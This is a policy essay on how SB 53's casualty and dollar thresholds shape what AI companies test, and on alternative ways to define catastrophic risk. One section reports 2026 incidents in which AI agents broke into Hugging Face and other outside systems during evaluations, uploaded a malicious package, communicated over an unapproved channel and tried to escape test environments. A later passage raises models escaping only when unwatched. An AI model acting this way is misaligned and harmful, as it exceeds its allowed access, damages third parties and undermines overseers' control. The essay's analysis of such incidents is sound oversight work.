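Companies' own definitions of catastrophe could still have influenced what they test. OpenAI began in 2023 by looking for warning signs of catastrophes, which favoured severe risks. But companies can focus on severe risks without setting a numerical threshold. Neither Anthropic nor Google puts a casualty figure in its voluntary framework, and both track weapons and automated AI research. A general focus on severe harm therefore explains what companies test better than a specific threshold does, whether 50 deaths or thousands.

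After SB 53 took effect, the change in companies' documents was clearer than any change in their tests. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. As part of this change, Anthropic and OpenAI keep compliance frameworks alongside their voluntary ones, and Anthropic cites both of its frameworks in the Opus 5.5 card. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

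Google's October report is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single-incident rule sets the company's priorities. Loss of control takes up the most space, but among the three kinds of misuse the report assesses, manipulation gets about 15 pages, compared with 12 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and seven for cyberattacks. Yet the harm from manipulation is harder to measure by deaths in a single incident than the harm from weapons or cyberattacks. Page counts are only a rough guide to priorities, though, and manipulation may need more explanation because the tests are new.

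SB 53 also gives every large developer the same definition of catastrophe, so that definition cannot be the reason their tests differ. The index's reviewers noted that Meta had left out evaluations of manipulation and that xAI had no data on automated AI research. They considered OpenAI's coverage the broadest.

### Other explanations

Companies tend to test what is easy to measure, which explains several of the gaps. This is consistent with the shortage of long trials with users, and it probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. It also explains why mental health tests mostly score what the chatbot writes rather than what happens to the user.

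But it does not explain the treatment of discrimination. Silva counted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, so researchers have many ways to measure these harms. Yet most company frameworks set no threshold at which unequal treatment of racial groups would trigger safeguards. The study found two exceptions among the frameworks it considered: NVIDIA's, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Other companies could therefore include discrimination too.

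Silva argues that the boundary between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Some researchers had found that toxic-language filters or safety training harmed speakers of African American English, but they presented this as an ethical problem. This is good evidence that safety researchers pay little attention to racial harm, but weaker evidence about why. A researcher might neglect the subject because of prejudice, training, funding or a belief that others are already working on it.

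Staff expertise and outside partnerships also affect what companies test. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had developed virology tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SecureBio but had not tested the model for chemical risks. A chemical attack can kill more than 50 people, and SB 53 lists chemical and biological weapons together, so the casualty threshold doesn't explain why Anthropic tested for one and not the other. Having a partner that specialises in biology might explain it, as might a belief that pandemics could kill far more people. By September 2026, Anthropic was assessing chemical and biological risks together.

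Government interest gives companies a strong reason to test for national security risks, whatever SB 53 requires. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the department used an export-control order and cited national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A company that has lost access to its market this way has a reason to test for dangerous cyber abilities. But companies chose cybersecurity as a testing category years before the order, so the order can only explain why they have kept or expanded it.

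Lawsuits explain the tests for harms with identifiable victims better than the thresholds do. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before their relatives died by suicide. Each case may concern a single death, far below any catastrophe threshold. OpenAI now has separate tests for users under 18, covering risks including self-harm, emotional reliance and eating disorders. The company does not attribute these tests to the lawsuits, and public criticism or concern for teenagers could have led to them instead.

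Reputation is the hardest explanation to test because it could account for almost any choice a company makes. A company might publicise its work on bioweapons to look responsible, or test conversations with teenagers to avoid a scandal. One of the index's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise small differences in safety as a reason to choose their products. To distinguish concern for reputation from sincere concern about harm, researchers would need to find tests that a company ran but did not publicise, or publicised but did not use in its decisions.

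Finally, company leaders may believe that rare disasters matter most. Google says it chose its risk domains because early research suggested that severe risk was most likely to arise there. Data on past epidemics supports this view for pathogens, since the largest epidemics cause nearly all the expected deaths. People who believe this would tend both to write high harm thresholds and to fund tests for severe risks, so the thresholds and tests would appear together even if neither caused the other.

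This is the strongest reason to doubt that the thresholds explain what companies test. If OpenAI deleted its casualty figures but its staff kept the same beliefs, they would probably still test for bioweapons. Written rules may matter later, when a new employee proposes an unfamiliar test or a manager wants to cut costs. Staff can then apply a threshold without reconsidering the judgement behind it.

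### What changed after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered real outside systems during cyber tests. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, and nobody reported deaths or billion-dollar losses from them.

OpenAI nevertheless introduced strict controls on training and evaluations to fix weaknesses that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed. When it found soon afterwards that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, it encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored every task in which the model used tools, and set up automatic alerts to staff who could stop a task. It also required new models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely, and paused work that did not meet the new rules.

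According to OpenAI, the break-in prompted its first controls, and the prospect of a Critical rating prompted stronger ones. This is fairly direct evidence that a capability threshold can change how a company responds to a risk it already tracks, but it does not show that a harm threshold determines which risks the company tracks.

In its summary of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain. It did this without adding up any losses. When a model enters a stranger's computer, it may do little damage, but the incident may still show that the developer understands the model less well than it thought.

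The incidents also seem to have influenced what Anthropic tests. One of its models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to Mowshowitz, by November the card for Mythos 5.2 covered the model's tendency to publish harmful content in such repositories and its attempts to escape closed test environments.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, though it called the impact minimal. But tests without internet access are less realistic and may miss behaviour that appears only when the model can reach the real world.

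These changes are evidence against the idea that companies act only on harms large enough to pass a threshold. They are weaker evidence about harms outside the tracked categories, because the incidents involved cyberattacks and loss of control, which companies already feared could become catastrophic. A company that cared only about catastrophes might respond the same way, treating a small break-in as a warning of a larger one.

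The deaths that led to lawsuits over chatbots are a useful comparison because suicide is outside the tracked categories. After public concern about these deaths, OpenAI added tests and protections, but it did not create a capability threshold for mental health or announce a pause in training. The response may have been less drastic because suicide is not in a tracked category, but the nature of the problem could also explain it. OpenAI can change how a chatbot replies without stopping a training run, whereas an agent that breaks into computers may cause damage before anyone releases it.

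### The reporting rules and California's lawsuit

SB 53's reporting rules may not have covered these incidents. They involved no reported injuries and no losses near $1 billion, so the only kind of critical safety incident that might apply is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in might qualify under that rule. In its August investigation, METR found that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated through an unapproved message board. The state would have to show that this was deception and that it raised the risk of a harm causing more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could argue that the break-in happened during a test, but the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking.

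The case for reporting is weaker for Anthropic. Its September assessment of four cyber incidents found no attempt at concealment. If that is right and nobody was injured, the incidents probably did not fit any of the legal categories. Anthropic disclosed them anyway and then made larger changes than the law would have required.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That allegation does not depend on a minimum number of victims. SB 53 does not ban developing a risky model, so the claim probably relies at least partly on other law.

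If the state wins on that basis, companies will have a legal reason to test for harms well below SB 53's thresholds. California filed the suit after OpenAI and Anthropic made their changes between July and October, so the suit cannot have caused them. However, the companies may have expected legal trouble, and that expectation could have influenced them as much as an actual lawsuit.

### A study that could settle it

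SB 53 was not the original source of the categories, because the categories came first. The exact numbers probably don't matter much, since Anthropic and Google chose similar categories without using any. The evidence so far is weak on whether the general habit of defining risk by severity keeps other harms from getting more attention, because only a few companies have published frameworks, and they share researchers, testers and critics. The same laws also reached several of them at about the same time.

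A researcher would have difficulty isolating the effect of California's definition by comparing how companies above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold changed their tests after January 2026. Few companies are close to the threshold, and the larger ones also attract more lawsuits and government attention. European rules also took effect during the same period.

An experiment would work better. A researcher could give safety staff a fixed budget and a list of proposed tests for harms such as Release, Shared fault, Small risk and Slow harm. Half the staff would get California's definition of catastrophe, and the other half instructions to reduce expected harm. Within each half, the researcher would tell some people that a reliable test already existed for every harm, and tell the rest that tests for Small risk and Slow harm still had to be developed.

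Suppose people with California's definition spent 5% of their budget on Small risk when they had no ready-made test. If changing only the definition raised that share to 20%, the definition would matter a lot. If the share rose to 20% only when people had a reliable test, measurement would be the main obstacle. If neither change made much difference, the staff's own beliefs would be a better explanation.

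The study would need about 128 participants to compare the two definitions. By the rule of thumb used for trials of chatbots, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 64 people per group. The same participants could be used to compare the two levels of test availability, but detecting whether the definition matters more when a test is available would require many more people. Participants may spend an imaginary budget differently from a real one, particularly when no manager is waiting to release a product.

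The researcher should therefore also examine companies' records of tests that staff proposed and managers rejected. Each record would need to include the date, cost, estimated harm and reason for the decision. If managers often rejected affordable, reliable tests because the harm fell below a threshold, that would be direct evidence that the threshold distorts testing. If they mostly cited cost or doubts about the method, lowering the threshold would change little. Companies would probably have to share these records in confidence, since a list of rejected safety tests would help anyone preparing to sue them.

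## Other ways to draw the line

Legislators need some way to define which risks a law covers, whatever effect harm thresholds have on testing. With a fixed number, companies know in advance what counts, officials have less discretion, and courts have a definite standard to enforce. A fixed number can also keep a law narrow enough to pass. The alternatives cover more kinds of harm, but each lacks some of these advantages.

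### What a fixed number does well

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of two ways to write a law. With a rule, such as a speed limit, legislators decide in advance what people may do. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides after someone has acted what the standard required. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. When people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it.

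In SB 53, the figure of 50 people is a rule, but "single incident" and "foreseeable and material" are standards, which take judgment to apply. The number is also harder to apply to a risk than to an event. Officials can count the dead after an outbreak, but a company deciding whether to release a model can only estimate how many people an outbreak might kill. If its estimates run from 5 to 5,000, it can't easily tell whether the risk meets a threshold of 50. Bright lines work better for deciding which companies and models a law covers, because a company can look up its revenue and the computing power it used.

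SB 53's narrow scope probably helped it become law after the veto of SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The business groups that had asked for changes welcomed the amendments but still wanted more. These concessions reduced companies' duties and the number of companies covered. But the casualty threshold fell over the same period, so there is little sign that the bill needed a high one to pass.

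A threshold written into law can also become outdated. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group ARI (2025) argues that Congress can take years to update a law even when everyone agrees on the change, so a federal agency should be able to adjust which companies and incidents a law covers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give an official only some of that power. The official could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would have no similar power over the harm threshold, which uses the same figures as California's, 50 people and $1 billion.

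### Adding up harm that shares a cause

Legislators could add up all the harm from one cause over a fixed period, as insurers do with aggregate covers and batch clauses. The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

> Deaths, serious injuries and property losses within any 36-month period count as arising from a single incident if the same defect or pattern of behaviour in a frontier model, or in successive versions of it, caused them. Statistical evidence may establish the total without identifying each person harmed.

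Developers would apply the clause when they assessed a model, and the state's attorney general could challenge their conclusions. Both would need records of what each version of the model did and a way to link those records to later deaths or losses.

If legislators kept SB 53's conduct list, the clause would have a modest effect. If an unsupervised model stole $10 million from each of 200 companies in a year, the thefts would count as one $2 billion incident instead of 200 small ones. Ordinary software faults would still not count, so there would be little risk of the law covering too much, but Shared fault, Small risk and Slow harm would not count either.

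Without the conduct list, the clause would cover all three, along with a lot of ordinary product harm. A defect that caused 17 deaths or serious injuries a year would pass the threshold in three years. So would a billing error that cost a billion chatbot users 34 cents each per year, though few people would call that a catastrophe.

Raising the threshold for combined losses would not solve this problem neatly. At a threshold of 250 casualties, Small risk, with 300 deaths in three years, would still count, but Slow harm, with 60, would not. It would be better to keep the low threshold and attach lighter duties to it, such as investigating the cause and publishing the findings. The length of the period matters too. With a two-year limit, Slow harm would reach only 40 deaths and fall below the low threshold.

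The causation problem is harder to fix. Suppose, as before, that a billion users would have 90,000 suicides a year without the chatbot, and that it causes another 100. The chance that the chatbot caused any given death is then about 1 in 900. If a court required proof that it probably caused each death, none of the 100 would count. The clause avoids this by allowing statistical evidence, but chance alone would typically move the three-year total by about 520 deaths, which would hide the 300 that the chatbot caused. The clause would therefore cover small risk, but the harm would probably remain unprovable. Slow harm would be easier to prove if the dangerous advice appeared in the logs.

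This rule would change what companies test. To assess Release, a company needs to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen at all. To apply the sample clause, it would need to know how often the model gives dangerous advice and how many people follow it. It would have to sample many ordinary conversations and include the number of users in its threat models. If every common defect triggered the full duties for catastrophic risk, safety staff would have less time for pathogens and cyberattacks.

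### Lighter duties for smaller events

A law can also have a lower tier, as Google's framework does, so that smaller events lead to reports or investigations instead of restrictions on a model. For example, the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* would require developers to report a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, whereas California requires these reports only when someone is killed or injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

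The developer needs little data to apply such a rule, because it only has to notice that the event happened. But someone has to define the event, which can be difficult. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. For AI, a broad definition of "loss of control" could include every model that briefly left its test environment, and regulators might receive more reports than they could read.

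The commentary also points out that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents, so they would depend on what the developer chose to tell them. It adds that a fall in reports might mean that models had learned to escape only when nobody was watching.

A lower tier could instead use smaller harm thresholds, covering any incident with more than 10 casualties or $100 million of damage, whatever the model had done. Companies would then have a reason to model medium-sized accidents, such as a faulty AI system that disrupts a hospital. They could often reuse existing tests, so this would divert little effort from the worst cases. But Small risk and Slow harm would still fall below the thresholds unless legislators also added the deaths together, because each death would otherwise count as a separate incident.

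### Limiting probability as well as size

SB 53 sets a size for catastrophic harm but no maximum probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes thresholds that include both. For example, a company might accept no more than a certain increase in the chance that criminals use its model to cause a given amount of damage. The researchers, who work at GovAI, think companies should start experimenting with such limits, but they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them.

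They don't recommend stopping a release solely because an estimate exceeds the limit. The estimates are too unreliable for that, so they would use the limit mainly to help set capability thresholds. The invented pathogen example from earlier shows how this could work. Two attackers a year each have a 0.5% chance of success without the model, and a success kills 500 people. If p is the chance of success with the model, then:

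**added deaths per year = 2 × 500 × (p − 0.005)**

If the limit is 10 added deaths a year and there are two attempts a year, an attacker's chance of success, p, can be no higher than 1.5%. The company would therefore set its capability threshold at the level of help that raises that chance from 0.5% to 1.5%. With 20 attempts a year, the highest acceptable chance would be 0.6%. Setting the threshold this way is better than choosing it by intuition, because outsiders could see which assumption had determined it.

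The same visibility gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor can easily manipulate the overall estimate. Regulators could also check the estimates, though this would require considerable expertise.

Small risk and Slow harm, with 100 and 20 expected deaths a year, would exceed a limit of 10. Release would not, because a 1% chance of 500 deaths is five expected deaths a year. This is almost the reverse of California's definition. A regulator who wanted to keep attention on outbreaks would need a separate limit on the probability of large events, like the British limit of one in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

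Copying numbers from other industries won't settle where to put these limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They also report that many regulators limit the risk to any individual to one in a million a year. Small risk is a tenth of that limit. For a product with a billion users, the one-in-a-million limit would permit 1,000 deaths a year, so it makes more sense for the neighbours of a chemical plant than for the users of a popular chatbot.

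Comparing each new model only with those already available can weaken a limit further. If five companies in turn release models that each add eight deaths a year by this measure, each model stays below a limit of 10, but together they add 40. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, warns that this kind of comparison is a "slippery slope" for this reason.

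The two proposals differ on benefits. Koessler and colleagues would allow more risk from a technology that brought greater benefits. The Berkeley researchers would weigh benefits against lesser risks, but think no benefit could justify an intolerable one. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* is closer to Koessler and colleagues' approach, since it would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. But it weighs benefits of every kind against catastrophic risks only, so it would count a chatbot's small benefits to a billion people and ignore small harms to the same people.

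### Naming the risks without a number

A legislature could list the risks that companies must assess without setting a minimum for how much harm a risk must threaten. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 federal proposal that covers loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. A casualty threshold would miss almost all harm to civil liberties and competition.

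The Berkeley researchers chose eight risk categories, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Their first draft covered only malicious use. They broadened it after concluding from workshops and new policy proposals that the cumulative effects of AI in important areas of life were the most likely source of hidden harm. Their definition of intolerable risk includes chains of related events and simultaneous failures, so the harm need not come from a single incident.

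A list needs less data than the other rules because nobody has to estimate deaths to decide whether a risk belongs on it. It guarantees that companies at least write a threat model for each entry. The compliance frameworks include manipulation, which suggests that this can work. But OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation, so listing a risk doesn't seem to produce a good test.

The same difficulty arises in deciding how much of a listed harm is too much. For weapons, the Berkeley researchers would set the threshold where a model becomes substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources. This is a capability threshold much like OpenAI's. For misinformation, they give a sample threshold based on how far false claims spread, but leave the percentages as "x" and "y". They would have regulators set the acceptable levels of harm on graded scales, with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths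 and 11 to 100 deaths, and would leave a margin of safety.

A list also goes out of date and can omit harms from the start. None of the eight categories clearly covers a chatbot that gives a few people fatal advice by mistake. A company that divided its effort evenly would devote only an eighth of it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is hard to justify if pathogens could cause most of the expected deaths. A list therefore needs some ranking by severity, even if the law leaves the ranking to an agency.

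### Leaving the meaning to the company

Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, so it can cover dangers that are hard to quantify, such as sabotage that only raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Staff can investigate an unfamiliar risk without first showing that it could injure more than 50 people. Any kind of evidence is enough if it persuades the company's own decision-makers.

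The same freedom lets a company leave out any risk it finds inconvenient, even a severe one, so the worst cases stay covered only if its leaders take them seriously. In Kaplow's terms, this isn't really a legal standard, because no court decides what the words mean. New York's original ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm was a standard, since a judge could have disagreed with the developer about which risks were unreasonable.

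Undefined terms cause more trouble when a law attaches consequences to them. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation bases its evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rules on "severe risk" but never defines the term. An employee could not be sure that a report about a dangerous model would be protected. Khan also notes that liability usually depends on whether someone behaved carelessly, so making it depend on the severity of the harm would leave victims of smaller harms without a remedy.

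### Watching for diffuse harm after release

Legislators could leave the definition of catastrophe unchanged and create a separate duty for widely used products. For example, a company whose chatbot had more than 100 million users might have to study how the chatbot affects them every year and publish the results. The duty would apply without proof that anyone had died. The EU's AI Act already lets regulators consider the number of users.

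In 2025, California's expert group proposed requiring developers to report harmful events and letting users report them voluntarily, according to the Assembly committee. SB 53 covers both kinds of report, but only for critical safety incidents, and the state doesn't have to review reports from the public. Extending the system to deaths suspected to result from bad advice would give investigators leads on Slow harm.

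Reports alone could not show how common a harm was. Companies would also have to supply usage records, and independent researchers would have to combine those records with health data or run trials. Even then, a small risk might not show up in the death figures.

The duty would also miss models that anyone can download. As Khan notes about incident reporting, a developer can't observe what happens once the weights are public.

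Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, so it can't replace testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. But it could improve tests for other harms. If investigators found that deaths followed a particular kind of medical advice, the company could write a threat model for it and test the next version before release. This work needs epidemiologists and psychologists more than virologists, so it would compete with work on the worst cases mainly for money. It might also help researchers estimate the risk of those cases, since Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to make estimates of larger risks more reliable.

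### The four cases under each rule

The table shows which harms each rule would cover. It uses the same assumptions as before, including a 1% yearly chance each for Release and Shared fault. The lower tier is the invented one for incidents with more than 10 casualties or $100 million in damage, and the named list comes from the Berkeley researchers. For the limit on expected harm, every $13 million lost in Shared fault counts as one death.

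| Rule | Release | Shared fault | Small risk | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Three-year total, with the conduct list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Three-year total, without the conduct list | Yes | Yes, if the losses are property losses | On paper, but probably unprovable | Yes, if investigators can link the deaths to the advice |
| Lower tier for single incidents | Yes, and the full duties apply too | Only if the failures are one incident | No | No |
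| No more than 10 expected deaths a year | No: 5 | No: about 1.5 | Yes: 100 | Yes: 20 |
| No more than a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more | Yes: the chance is 1 in 100 | No: it measures only deaths | No | No |
| Named list without a number | Yes | Perhaps, as socioeconomic disruption | Probably not | Probably not |
| Plain meaning | Very likely | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides |
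| Monitoring after release | Too late to prevent it | Only if the duty includes business losses | Studied, but hard to detect | Yes, if investigators can trace the deaths |
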